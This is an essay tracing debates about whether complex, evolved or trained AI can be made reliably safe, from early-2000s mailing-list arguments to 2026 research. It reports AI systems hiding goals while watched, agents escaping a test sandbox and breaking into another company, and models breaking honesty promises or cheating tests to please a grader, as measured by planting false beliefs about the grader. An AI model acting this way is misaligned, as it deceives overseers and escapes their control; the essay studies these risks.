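Leitl thought people were too stupid to design a mind, but Richard Loosemore thought that being cleverer would not help much. He tried to explain why in *The Relevance of Complex Systems* (Loosemore, 2005), on 7 September 2005, during a bad-tempered argument with Yudkowsky on SL4. He expected any mind that could learn about the world to be a complex system, whose behaviour could not be predicted from its local rules. If so, Yudkowsky could not guarantee from a design that an AI would be Friendly, and was wasting his time trying.

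### The argument in five steps

Loosemore continued the next day with a second post, part of which he wrote as a letter from an imaginary complexity theorist. Together the two posts make this argument:

1. An AGI has to form its own concepts from experience and connect them to things in the world.
2. With finite computing power, it can do this only if it has many parts that adapt to one another and to their surroundings.
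3. Systems with such parts nearly always behave chaotically, freeze, or show regularities in the whole that nobody can derive from the rules of the parts.
4. Designers who give the parts Bayesian rules therefore have no good reason to expect the whole to reason in a Bayesian way.
5. For the same reason, they cannot guarantee that the AI will be Friendly.

Bayesian rules are the rules of probability by which Yudkowsky's imagined AI changed its mind when its programmers called an action unFriendly.

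Yudkowsky accepted the first step, since he wanted his AI to learn about butterflies by looking at them. The second step is more doubtful. In his follow-up post, Loosemore conceded that the Bayesian core of a design might be as predictable as any ordinary program. But a mind also needs machinery that forms concepts and ties them to what its sensors detect, and he expected to find the most adaptive parts there. He thought Bayesian designers had overlooked this because they typed in the concepts themselves, which was the hardest part of the machine's work.

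For the fourth step, Loosemore compared such a design to laying flat tiles on a gently curved surface. The first few tiles fit well, but gaps appear as the tiled area grows. He similarly expected an AI with a few tidy pieces of knowledge to work well for a while and then gradually stop working.

He gave no worked example, so this one is invented. Suppose one part of a mind receives a clue that makes rain twice as likely as no rain. It sends this result to a second part, which sends it back. If the first part counts the returned result as new evidence, its odds on rain rise from 2:1 to 4:1. Once it has counted the same clue ten times, the odds are 1,024:1. Each part has followed its rule for combining evidence, yet the whole mind is almost certain of rain from one weak clue. A designer can spot this loop between two parts, but it is much harder to spot when millions of concepts influence one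 another and keep forming new links.

### Conway's Game of Life

Loosemore's main example was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented around 1970. Nobody plays it in the usual sense. It is a cellular automaton like the ones Chalmers described. Its square cells are either alive or dead, and each has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. At every step, all the cells change at once by the same rules:

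- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

Suppose three live cells sit in a horizontal row, with nothing else alive nearby. Each end cell has only one live neighbour, so it dies. The middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells directly above and below the middle one each touch all three live cells, so they come alive. The row has become a column, and one step later it becomes a row again.

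Other patterns are harder to foresee. A glider is a group of five live cells that changes shape for four steps and then reappears one cell further along a diagonal. A glider gun sends out gliders forever. Conway wrote the rules, but he guessed wrongly that no pattern could grow without limit, and offered $50 to whoever settled the question. A group at MIT led by Bill Gosper won the money by finding a glider gun.

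Loosemore asked whether anyone could write equations that would take in the rules of Life and produce a description of every regular pattern. He was sure that nobody ever would, because no such equations exist. His claim has considerable mathematical support. Patterns in Life can form a general-purpose computer, so a procedure that could always tell whether one pattern will eventually lead to another could also tell whether any computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

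But the people who built computers in Life designed them, arranging guns so that streams of gliders would carry signals and collide in known ways. They could not have predicted what an arbitrary pattern would do, but they chose patterns they understood. Similarly, programmers can prove useful things about programs they write with a proof in mind, although Turing's proof rules out a method for predicting the behavior of every possible program. Life therefore shows that most systems of this kind may be unpredictable, but it doesn't show that a designer could not find a predictable one that thinks.

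Loosemore could answer that one stray glider can wreck a computer made of gliders, and that a mind that learns from the world is disturbed all the time. His argument therefore depends heavily on its second step. He supported that step by appealing to the vast number of adaptive systems that complexity researchers had studied, but he named hardly any. The researchers' sample may also be unrepresentative, since they tend to study systems that surprise people. For example, few of them write about the adaptive filter that removes the echo from a telephone line, which does what its designers wanted.

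When he collected his posts in August 2006, Loosemore added that he saw "overwhelming indications" that a Bayesian AGI would be complex, but was not saying that it *must* be. He said it would be extraordinarily interesting if it wasn't. This makes his position easier to defend, but it lets him conclude only that a guarantee was probably impossible.

### Yudkowsky asks for one prediction

Before Loosemore set out the argument, Yudkowsky asked him for one technical insight from "chaos theory" that helped people predict something observable better than chance. He promised to put the subject at the top of his reading list if the case was good enough. Loosemore replied that he had never been talking about chaos theory, which he considered irrelevant to AI. Yudkowsky then asked for one good predictive equation about minds that came from the study of complex systems. Loosemore refused, saying that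 he was attacking a whole approach, so no single equation could settle the matter.

Two weeks later, Wilson pointed out that nobody had met Yudkowsky's challenge. He thought complexity theory had produced a lot of hype, a little interesting mathematics and very few theories that predicted anything in other fields. He admitted that he was relying on the science press and that evidence would easily change his mind. A similar complaint appears in *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, a later online dialogue, where one participant recalls trying several times to understand complexity researchers and coming away feeling that they weren't really saying anything.

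The demand was not quite fair, because Loosemore was claiming that something could not be done. The law that rules out perpetual motion machines is worth knowing even though it doesn't show how to build a better engine. However, physicists can point to centuries of failed machines and a well-tested theory that explains the failures. Loosemore could have listed projects whose designers expected one kind of overall behaviour from their local rules and got another. Instead he demanded that Yudkowsky show him a working system that formed new abstract concepts and contained nothing likely to make it complex. Nobody could show him one in 2005, when there was no working AGI of any kind.

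### A standard or a blueprint?

Yudkowsky also thought that Loosemore had misunderstood what Bayesian reasoning was for. Yudkowsky used it to measure how well a mind works, and compared it to aerodynamic lift. Knowing how to measure lift does not tell anyone how to build an aeroplane, but people who cannot measure it are unlikely to succeed. He offered to explain how an ideal Bayesian reasoner with infinite computing power would handle any three subtleties of real intelligence.

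To Loosemore, this offer sounded like something a Ptolemaic astronomer would say. Ptolemaic astronomers described the paths of the planets using epicycles, which are circles that move on other circles. With enough epicycles they could match any observation, even though the planets do not actually move that way. Loosemore thought Yudkowsky was likewise mistaking a formula that describes intelligence for the mechanism that produces it.

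Yudkowsky reversed the comparison in a passage that Loosemore quotes. If planets moved in ellipses but calculating ellipses took too much computation, an astronomer would have to use epicycles as an approximation, and would choose much better ones if they remembered that the true path was an ellipse. Similarly, he argued, a real mind lacks the computing resources for ideal Bayesian reasoning and has to use shortcuts, so its designer needs to know what the shortcuts are supposed to approximate.

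The two positions are compatible. A bird contains no equations of lift, but it flies well to the extent that its wings produce enough lift. Similarly, a mind might use mechanisms that look nothing like probability theory and still reach roughly the conclusions that the theory prescribes. So Yudkowsky did not have to believe that Bayesian parts add up to a Bayesian whole, and Loosemore's fourth step does little to weaken this use of the theory.

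But knowing how to measure success isn't enough to succeed, as Yudkowsky himself said. An engineer who can measure lift can tell that one wing is better than another, but still needs to know a lot about metal before promising that either will stay attached. Loosemore's fourth step applies more directly to Wilson, who wanted an AI that was "Bayesian from the ground up" and expected its rational parts to make a rational whole. Wilson's framework would limit how the parts could interact, and a good framework would presumably keep them from counting the same clue ten times, but he had not yet shown that his could do so at a practical speed.

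Yudkowsky agreed that people sometimes build things without understanding them. He said he had once been willing to explore blindly too, but had given it up because he wanted to build a Friendly AI, not just any AI. He allowed that he might one day study complexity theory and be amazed that he had tried to do without it, but his time was limited and other people were recommending other subjects.

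### "The Futility of Emergence"

In *The Futility of Emergence*, an essay published in August 2007, Yudkowsky objected to people who said "Intelligence is an emergent phenomenon!" as if that explained intelligence. Everything larger than a quark is emergent in the usual sense, so the statement rules nothing out, and someone who accepts it can make no new predictions about minds. He suggested deleting "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magic", and checking whether the sentence conveys any less. He had no objection to saying that one thing emerges from another if a specific model follows, as when chemistry is said to emerge from interactions between atoms, which quantum electrodynamics describes in detail.

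Anyone who plans to connect a lot of simple units and wait for a mind to emerge has a serious problem, because the plan doesn't help them choose the units or the connections. Some of the looser talk about self-organisation on the mailing lists has the same problem.

Loosemore's argument mostly survives the test, because he used emergence to make a prediction rather than to explain intelligence. He predicted that designers who choose local rules because they resemble the behaviour they want from the whole will be disappointed. This rules out a working AGI whose behaviour its makers derived in advance. The argument is weaker in another respect. Loosemore thought fifty years of stalled AI projects were just what one would expect from his theory, but slow computers or ignorance of how minds work would have produced the same record.

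### Is it enough to predict the goals?

Wilson gave the most direct answer to Loosemore's fifth step, arguing that only an AI's goals need to stay within bounds. Wilson pointed out that such an AI would be complex in some respects and not in others, like many existing technologies. The internet is a reasonable example, since nobody can predict its traffic from one second to the next, but the rules for sending a file ensure that missing pieces are noticed and sent again.

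The Game of Life supports him here. A dead cell comes alive only if it touches live ones, so no pattern can spread by more than one cell per step. If everything alive fits inside a square of 10 by 10 cells, then after 100 steps everything alive will fit inside a square of 210 by 210. This limit follows from the local rules and holds for every pattern, including those whose behaviour nobody can otherwise predict. A system can therefore be complex in Loosemore's sense and still have limits that its designer can prove, so the fifth step of Loosemore's argument does not follow from the third.

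However, this limit is easy to prove because it concerns cells, and the rules are about cells. Wilson would have no similarly quick proof that a pattern would never produce a glider gun, because guns are not part of the rules.

A friendliness goal such as "do not harm people" depends on what the AI counts as a person and as harm. The AI has to learn those concepts, and Loosemore expected the learning machinery to be the complex part. Even if the programmers locked the goal so that no rewrite could change it, the AI's concept of a person could gradually change over the years until it no longer included anyone in a coma. The goal's wording would be the same, but the AI would now harm people it was built to protect.

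Wilson would have counted this as a failure, since he wanted to bound the AI's actual aims, not just the words in which it stores them. But then he would have had to bound some of the learned concepts too, so he could not have left all of the learning to emergence. Yudkowsky proposed in 2001 that the AI treat its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis. That would help if someone noticed the change and the AI listened, but it would not prove beforehand that the change could never happen.

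Wilson was therefore right that some guarantees are possible for complex systems, but he had not shown that the one he needed was among them. The brain, the only known general intelligence, did not support his case. He agreed that it is a complex system, called it "a horrible mess", and thought that anyone who wanted an AI with verifiable goals could learn little from it.

### A hundred designs a week

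Loosemore did think people could build an AGI. In 2005 he declined to explain how until his critics understood the problem. *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology* (2007), published in the proceedings of the 2006 AGI workshop, proposed that researchers stop trying to deduce the right local mechanisms and instead find them by systematic experiment. They would build many systems, vary the mechanisms, and record how each system behaved as a whole. Loosemore called this "theoretical psychology" because he wanted to begin with designs close to human cognition, where evolution had already found something that works.

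He had described the practical side on SL4 in October 2005, in a message that Wilson quotes. He wanted software that would let someone who was not an expert programmer produce 100 different designs for a mind. The researcher would give them all the same data, compare what happened inside them, and be ready to start on the next 100 within a week.

Wilson did not see how anyone could invent and enter a hundred designs a week unless the designs were very simple or very similar. If they were simple, the search would miss most of the detail that mattered, and if they were similar, it would cover an enormous space too slowly. Simple arithmetic supports his objection. If a design involves just 20 yes-or-no decisions, there are more than a million possibilities, and testing all of them at a hundred a week would take about 200 years. Wilson thought the plan might work if somebody had already built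 all the necessary modules and only the connections were in doubt, but then building the modules would be the hard part.

Loosemore said nobody had tried anything like his approach. Wilson disagreed, citing Eurisko, a program that modified itself. Its author, Doug Lenat, had tried hundreds of hand-made rules of thumb and many structural changes in the hope of finding a version that worked. According to Wilson, most researchers fall back on trial and error when a system performs worse than they hoped. Loosemore would have started with trial and error and done it more methodically.

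Starting near the human mind would greatly reduce the search, though nobody knew by how much. The method avoids predicting a mind from its rules, but it can only show how a system behaved in the tests. Loosemore accepted this and thought there could be "other indications of Friendliness", but he did not say in these posts what they were.

### What Goertzel learned from Webmind

Ben Goertzel had already tried to build a mind that would organise itself. His "psynet model" described a mind as a population of small agents that recognise patterns in one another and create new agents to represent those patterns. He wrote a first version in 1994, in an elegant but inefficient programming language. Goertzel (2001) recalls in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, a personal history of his company Webmind, that this version did little except run out of memory.

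The second attempt began in 1997. Its early versions found some links between the news and the financial markets, but Goertzel concluded from them that a few general-purpose kinds of agent would not be enough. In late summer 1998 his team divided the system into modules for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning, feelings and so on, each with its own specialised agents. In *Digital Intuition*, Goertzel and colleagues still considered the psynet model workable in principle, but they had concluded that self-organisation was "not in itself a sufficient principle" for making a thinking machine, and they pointed out that human brains are born with a lot of specialised wiring. The system also did not learn grammar well enough from raw text, so they gave it rules written by linguists, and then had to find a way for it to revise them through experience.

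By early 2001 all the modules ran together for the first time, with millions of nodes and billions of links. Goertzel reported that the system was hundreds of times too slow to teach. He also reported that it was very hard to adjust, because it had hundreds of settings that affected one another. If only 20 of those settings interacted, and each had three sensible values, there would be about 3.5 billion combinations. At an hour per test, trying them all would take some 400,000 years. Goertzel's team could not work out the right values by reasoning either, and the system was too slow for them to run many experiments.

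Webmind closed in April 2001. The month before, its team expected to have a program capable of intelligent conversation within one to three years.

This is the closest the debate came to a test of Loosemore's argument. Goertzel's team had written every module and thought they knew how the modules should work together, yet they could not get the whole system to behave as they wanted. This supports Loosemore only modestly, because the money ran out while the team was still trying to make the system faster, and nobody found out how a well-tuned Webmind would have behaved. One engineer had just rewritten the most important parts in about 5,000 lines of code, compared with more than 750,000 in the earlier system, though many of those lines did routine work that the new version would still need.

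Goertzel later thought that Webmind had been too complicated. For Novamente, he wanted the simplest design from which all the phenomena of mind would emerge. He contrasted this with Marvin Minsky's approach, which he thought was an attempt to explicitly build in every aspect of the mind. This put Goertzel between the two camps. He would specify the parts and how they stored knowledge, as a designer does, but features like a sense of self would have to arise from the parts working together.

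Goertzel (2007) explained one of the processes that he hoped would make this happen. If the system often uses its nodes for "cat", "mouse", "tail" and "furry" together, it detects this and makes a new node for the whole group. It can then reason about the new node, which produces new patterns for it to detect. When the system applies the same process to its own activity, it builds a model of itself. Goertzel believed that if he got this feedback to work, he could get reflective awareness to work too. He estimated that building an "artificial infant" that lived in a simulated world would take another seven to ten person-years. He described a specific mechanism, so he was not using emergence as an empty explanation, but he could still only hope that a sense of self would follow.

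### Could a complex mind tune itself?

Goertzel agreed with Loosemore that an AGI would contain a lot of complexity, and that people would probably never manage to adjust all its settings from outside. But he argued on the AGI list that a properly built AGI would adjust its own settings. He recognized that the part doing the adjusting would also be complex and would need adjusting too. He suggested that each part could be tuned by a slightly less complex one, and that this chain could end in a part simple enough for a person to set by hand. He had not formally defined complexity, and Novamente did not contain such a chain, but he said it relied on similar logic in many places.

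Loosemore replied that adjusting the settings cannot repair a wrong design. He imagined an AI that stores a number with every statement to show how true it is, such as 0.9 for "I like cats". Suppose this works on a small scale but fails in a large system, and the only designs that work store no such numbers and instead calculate how true a statement is from many connected symbols when the question comes up. No change to the first AI's settings would give it such a design, so it would have to redesign itself.

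Ratcliff thought the two designs were less different than that, because the 0.9 might itself be a temporary result calculated from other facts, such as a fondness for a particular cat, Rosemary. Both designs would need tuning, and nobody had shown whether either could grow to the size of an AGI. Goertzel observed that he and Loosemore were both relying on intuition and had no proof.

Self-tuning might get a complex mind to work, but it would not make the mind easier to predict. An AI that chose hundreds of its own settings would be further from anything its builders had checked. Goertzel also wanted Novamente to notice which goals its behaviour seemed to serve and adopt them as explicit goals. An AI that had drifted into bad habits might then start to pursue them on purpose. Wilson wanted to make this sort of change impossible.

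## Could an evolved or trained AI be made safe?

In September 2000, J. R. Molloy proposed on the Extropians' list that people could watch AIs whose behavior they couldn't predict and terminate any that showed unfriendly tendencies, as a farmer culls a herd. He expected genetic programming to lead to superintelligence, as AIs competed and the winners had higher and higher IQs. He thought being able to terminate them was a tremendous advantage of artificial minds over children, since neither law nor ethics lets parents kill a child.

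### Leitl's two objections

Leitl greeted the idea with "derisive laughter" and raised two objections, undecidability and containment. He didn't explain the first, but he was probably thinking of Turing's proof that no general method can tell whether any given program will stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to almost any question about what programs compute, so no test can pick out exactly the harmless programs.

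A breeder of AIs wouldn't need to be right about every program if he kept only those he could prove harmless and destroyed the rest, including many that would have been fine. But this approach suits programmers much better, because they can write a program with a proof in mind. Hillis couldn't explain even the sorting programs he had evolved, so a breeder who insisted on proof would probably have to destroy all his AIs.

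Leitl's second objection was that a useful AI is also a dangerous one, and that people will use it widely if they can build or copy it easily. Given enough copies and time, he argued, it will either show a malignant tendency it always had or mutate into something dangerous.

A failure too rare for a breeder to notice can become likely once many copies of an AI are in use. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI does something disastrous once in a million hours of use, on average. A breeder who watches it for 10,000 hours has about a 1% chance of seeing this happen. If customers then run 10,000 copies day and night for a year, they should expect about 88 disasters in nearly 88 million hours of use.

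Leitl concluded that people could do "zilch" about it. That goes too far, because a company can release a product gradually and withdraw it after the first accident. But this works only while accidents are small enough for people to learn from them, and accidents involving the superintelligence that Molloy and Leitl were discussing might not be.

### Different goals, same behaviour

Even if every fault were common, culling could fail because a breeder chooses AIs by their behaviour, and AIs with different goals can behave identically while he is watching. Suppose he keeps the AIs that hand in all the money they find in a simulated office. One might care about honesty, another might want praise, and a third might have learned to hand in money only when a camera is on. All three pass, and he cannot tell which one cares about honesty.

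Human evolution is the best-known example. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet hardly anyone wants descendants above everything else. Eric Baum wrote in *What is Thought?*, in a passage Bill Hibbard quotes, that evolution leads to creatures with "an innate, programmed-in reward system". They avoid pain, eat when they are hungry, want their parents' approval and try to stop their children crying. For most of prehistory, people with these desires left many descendants. People who wanted descendants and calculated how to have them would have behaved in much the same way and also left many.

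Then people changed their surroundings. The taste for sugar that led their ancestors to ripe fruit now leads them to soft drinks. Many people use contraception to satisfy their desire for sex without reproducing, although that desire evolved because it led to reproduction. Their brains still work as before and have the same desires, but in the new conditions those desires no longer lead to the most descendants.

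An AI might go through a similar change when it gains power. In the simulated office, it can't do much except please the breeder. Afterwards it may have options that nobody could include in the test.

The comparison with human evolution has limits, though. Natural selection depended on one crude result per lifetime, and nobody was choosing what humans would want. A breeder can test an AI in thousands of situations, including strange ones, and can change the tests when they go wrong. So evolution shows that strong selection for one thing can produce minds that want something else, but it doesn't show how often this would happen to a careful breeder.

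### Hibbard's plan for machines that love people

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, hoped to avoid the problem by choosing the AI's inner rewards himself. He thought that rules of behaviour like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics were hopelessly ambiguous, and that it was better to give machines motives that would lead to safe behaviour. (He also wanted governments to regulate AI.)

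Hibbard published a plan in the 2001 paper *Super-Intelligent Machines*, which Yudkowsky quoted at length when the two argued about it on SL4 in June 2006. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones as their "innate emotional values". Human happiness would reinforce these machines' behaviour, and unhappiness would discourage it. The machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, so that they would not just pursue immediate smiles. Hibbard described their basic emotion as "unconditional love for all humans".

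Yudkowsky used this plan as an example of technical failure in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom was editing. He asked whether a superintelligence would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces if the hard-wired recogniser responded to a tiny picture of a smiley face as it did to a smiling person.

He supported this with a story about the US Army. Researchers supposedly trained a neural network to tell photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs of empty forest. It did so perfectly, but somebody later noticed that the network had learned to recognise the weather, because the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

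The tank story is apocryphal. Yudkowsky himself looked for a first-hand report and found none. But similar failures have happened. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them. It also cites a game-playing program that learned to run to the right when its trainers rewarded it for collecting a coin.

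### Can a superintelligence be that stupid?

One of Hibbard's two main complaints about the chapter was that reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem, not a particular algorithm for solving it. On his broad definition, even natural selection and the scientific method are examples, since survival reinforces genes and successful predictions reinforce theories. He had never claimed that a network like the Army's would be intelligent, so its failure had no bearing on his plan. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, added that the framework only separates an AI's motives from its means, a separation that Yudkowsky also made.

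The other complaint was that the smiley-face scenario contradicted itself, because it required an AI clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person.

Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could easily tell human smiles from molecular smiley faces, and so could an ordinary neural network, because the images consist of different pixels. The important question was which of them the AI would put in the class of things it tries to produce. In his example, the AI's trainers show it 15 pictures, labeling three human smiles "plus" and 12 pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car "minus". After the AI has developed further, it encounters 18 new things, including two human smiles, three molecular smiley faces and several galaxies. The 15 original labels fit both a rule that accepts only the human smiles and a rule that also accepts the molecular smiley faces.

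There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to sort the 18 new things, and none of them contradicts the labels. Most would strike a person as absurd, and any learning method favours some over others. But nothing in the 18 things makes one way correct, so looking at them more intelligently would not help. The trainers have to know how the AI sorted the first 15. Yudkowsky added that if the trainers had wanted a detector of cloudy days and the network had learned to find tanks, they would have called that the stupid result.

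The trainers also could not rely on correcting the AI later. While it was young, it could not make molecular smiley faces, so nobody would have had the chance to label one "minus". Once it could make them, Yudkowsky wrote, an enormous number of tiny smiles would far outweigh people's "frantic frowns".

### Hibbard's second plan

By then Hibbard had given up hard-wiring. In a 2004 paper he proposed two simultaneous sets of learning processes. The first would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognised. The second would learn how to act, reinforced by human happiness as recognised by the first. The AI could then adapt if people changed, for instance by moving into other kinds of bodies.

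Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because an AI that works for signs of agreement could build tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard answered that people agree very widely about what a human is and rely on this agreement whenever they talk. He argued that an intelligent machine would learn to classify things as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them.

That answer is partly circular. The machine can't check whether it agrees with people unless it already has some idea of what counts as a person and what counts as agreement. In the 2004 design, agreement comes from whoever the machine currently recognises as people, so if it began to count the speakers as people, their agreement would confirm its mistake. The design might still work if the machine started with a good enough idea of people and corrected small errors faster than it made new ones. Neither man gave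 a reason to think it would or wouldn't.

Hibbard also asked Yudkowsky to criticise an improved version of the plan in which, among other changes, the AI would count dead people as maximally unhappy. Suppose three people have happiness scores of 2, 8 and 8 out of 10, and the AI tries to raise the average. Killing the unhappy person would raise it from 6 to 8. If the dead person still counts, with a score of 0, the killing lowers the average to about 5.3. Yudkowsky called this sort of repair "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic", because it changed how the AI would add up happiness but not how it would learn what happiness was.

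Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about classification, and Hibbard adopted his wording, agreeing that the AI should "classify in the same way humans do". But Yudkowsky told Hibbard that the plan would destroy the world, when the example with 18 new things shows only that it might. He also thought reinforcement learning inadequate for intelligence, but did not argue for this in the exchange. Hibbard was right that one bad network can't refute a framework, and that a capable machine could learn human concepts, at least well enough to talk about them. For example, a language model of 2026 can correctly say that a molecular smiley face is not a happy person.

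Hibbard and Yudkowsky also had different standards for safety. Hibbard didn't believe anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, so he thought "more likely" was about the best anyone could achieve. Yudkowsky wanted much stronger assurance, but he no longer had a design to offer. When Hibbard mentioned *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard piece of probability theory. He still stood by some of its criticisms of other methods.

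### Would competition make AIs selfish?

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about goals that trainers give an AI by mistake. Others feared that AIs would acquire bad goals without any trainer, because the ones that looked after themselves would outlast the rest.

In January 2004 Yudkowsky argued on SL4 that Darwinian evolution was unlikely to have much effect on superintelligences. He thought such an effect would require not just limited resources and competition but also frequent deaths to free up resources, substantial differences in heritable traits and in reproduction, a connection between the two, and many generations.

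Perry Metzger disputed nearly every item. He wrote that many single-celled organisms evolve despite having no fixed lifespan, that companies and investment strategies evolve without genes, and that even slight advantages lead to big changes in the long run, like compound interest. He expected intelligent beings to design their descendants, but he also expected competition to still determine which designs lasted.

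The compound-interest argument is sound, but the effect it describes takes time. If one AI in a million has a trait that lets it leave 1% more copies than the others in each generation, the trait will take about 1,400 generations to spread to half the population. With a 10% advantage, it will take about 145. The AIs might redesign themselves completely long before that, which is roughly why Yudkowsky called intelligence a "vastly faster optimization process".

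Metzger also mentioned Russian experiments in which breeders had transformed wild animals within about a dozen generations. These show that selection can be quick, but in the most famous of them, the breeders produced tame foxes by selecting for tameness.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made a more careful version of Metzger's case in a 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argued that AIs in a competitive economy meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some leave more copies than others, and the copies resemble the originals. Since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, Hendrycks expected it to produce selfish AIs. Animals evolve altruism mainly towards relatives or others who can return the favour, and he thought neither kinship nor reciprocity was likely to protect humans from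 much more capable AIs.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied that Hendrycks had used "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions apply regardless of who or what does the selecting, so dog breeding meets them too. The expectation of selfishness comes from *blind* selection, where an animal's traits spread only by helping it survive and reproduce. Breeders of pet dogs often killed aggressive animals or kept them from mating, and many breeds became meek and obedient. Companies likewise decide which AIs to copy or drop.

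Boudry and Friederich also pointed out that developers copy ideas from rivals and redesign large parts of a system at once. Natural selection works mostly through small changes that parents pass to their offspring, so it has less effect on systems that change in these other ways.

They did not think domesticated AIs would necessarily be safe, since an army might breed aggressive ones on purpose. They also agreed with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral", copying themselves without human control and competing for money and computing time.

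This is a strong reply to Hendrycks, but it raises Molloy's problem again. Dogs don't know why their breeders keep some puppies and not others, but an AI that understood the criteria could act docile to survive. Boudry and Friederich replied that an AI would already have to be selfish to deceive anyone for selfish reasons, so the argument risked being circular. But an AI could have a reason to hide any goal its breeder would dislike, even an unselfish one. They expressly left such arguments aside because their paper was about natural selection.

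### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, three researchers in biology and AI, revived the dispute in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AIs reproduce in an open environment and human control weakens. They wrote that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs. In Tierra, for instance, short programs evolved that could not copy themselves and used their neighbours' copying code instead.

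Boudry observed in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the distinction is nearly the same as the one between domesticated and feral AI. He and his opponents therefore agreed that an ecosystem of AIs would be dangerous, but disagreed about how close such an ecosystem was and how safe breeding would be in the meantime.

According to a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where some of the work was done, developers are likely to select AIs for increasing cognitive ability, which may weaken the developers' control. *Evolving AI* (2026), a post on the Neurologica blog, noted that people have never bred an animal to be more intelligent than themselves. It also questioned the proposal to confine evolving AIs to a sealed computer environment until people understand them. Any control would add a selection pressure on the population, as antibiotics do on bacteria, and the AIs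 that escaped might be the ones that had seemed safest.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered Boudry's commentary in *Reply to Boudry*, arguing that breeding could fail too. As AIs become more complex, they wrote, people will be able to judge them only from outside, with tests that can miss rare catastrophic failures. Leitl had made a similar point to Molloy 26 years earlier. *Reply to Boudry* added that AI systems had already copied themselves without explicit instructions, breaking into other computers to do it.

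Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, conceded that testing an AI from outside carries some risk, but pointed out that dog breeders had worked that way for thousands of years. He also argued that a language model can only appear to deceive, because nothing about its future depends on whether it fools anyone, whereas a gene's future numbers depend on whether its deception works. Still, he supported a ban on releasing AIs that replicate themselves.

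Boudry may be right about what counts as "deception", but someone who relies on the model's answer suffers the same harm whether or not the word applies. And during training, a model's future does depend on how well its answers impress whoever scores them.

One reader answered Boudry by citing an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader saw this as self-preservation, but METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the break-in, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be to find out how the test was scored. Companies train their models by scoring them, so many generations of blind selection are not needed to explain that motive.

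### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores each of the model's attempts at a task. The grader is often another program, such as one that tests the model's code. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model whose goal is to do what they want and a model whose only goal is a high score will behave identically, like the AIs in the simulated office.

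Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate them. They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure this, they changed the belief and left the task alone:

1. They had a language model write thousands of false documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. Half of them described a grader that prefers one style of code, and half described users who prefer the opposite style.
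2. They trained one copy of the model they were testing on these documents. They trained a second copy on documents in which the grader and the users had swapped preferences.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the styles they used.

The styles were harmless alternatives, such as single or double quotation marks. If each copy uses the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'. The researchers ran the same comparison with OpenAI's leadership in place of the users, and with fictional European laws.

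The researchers had first tried a simpler version that used documents about only one party's preferences, but it failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given a document saying that European law required a certain style, and it inferred that the leadership must want that style too. The researchers also avoided telling the model what the grader liked, because a capable model may detect that this is a test and give the answer it predicts the testers want. When checked on models trained to please a known party, the final method identified the right party every time on short programming tasks.

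They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that trained only for ability, not safety. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

They also tested something more serious than quotation marks. The model had promised to be honest, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set said the reverse. This is how often the model broke its promise:

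| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing about doubled the odds that the early copy would break a promise, and multiplied the odds for the late copy by nearly 70. The choice was often explicit in the late copy's reasoning.

The late copy's 87% is about the same as its rate of broken promises before it had read any documents, so the documents about a grader who rewards finishing changed very little. The 9% is more striking because it shows that this copy would mostly keep its promise once it believed that honesty earned the reward.

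In a separate experiment, they tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Learning one kind of cheating seems to have made the model more sensitive to graders in general.

These results partly support both Hibbard and Yudkowsky. The late copy of o3 understood what honesty was and what its developers preferred, as Hibbard would have expected of an intelligent machine. It still broke its promise, so learning human concepts did not give it human-approved goals.

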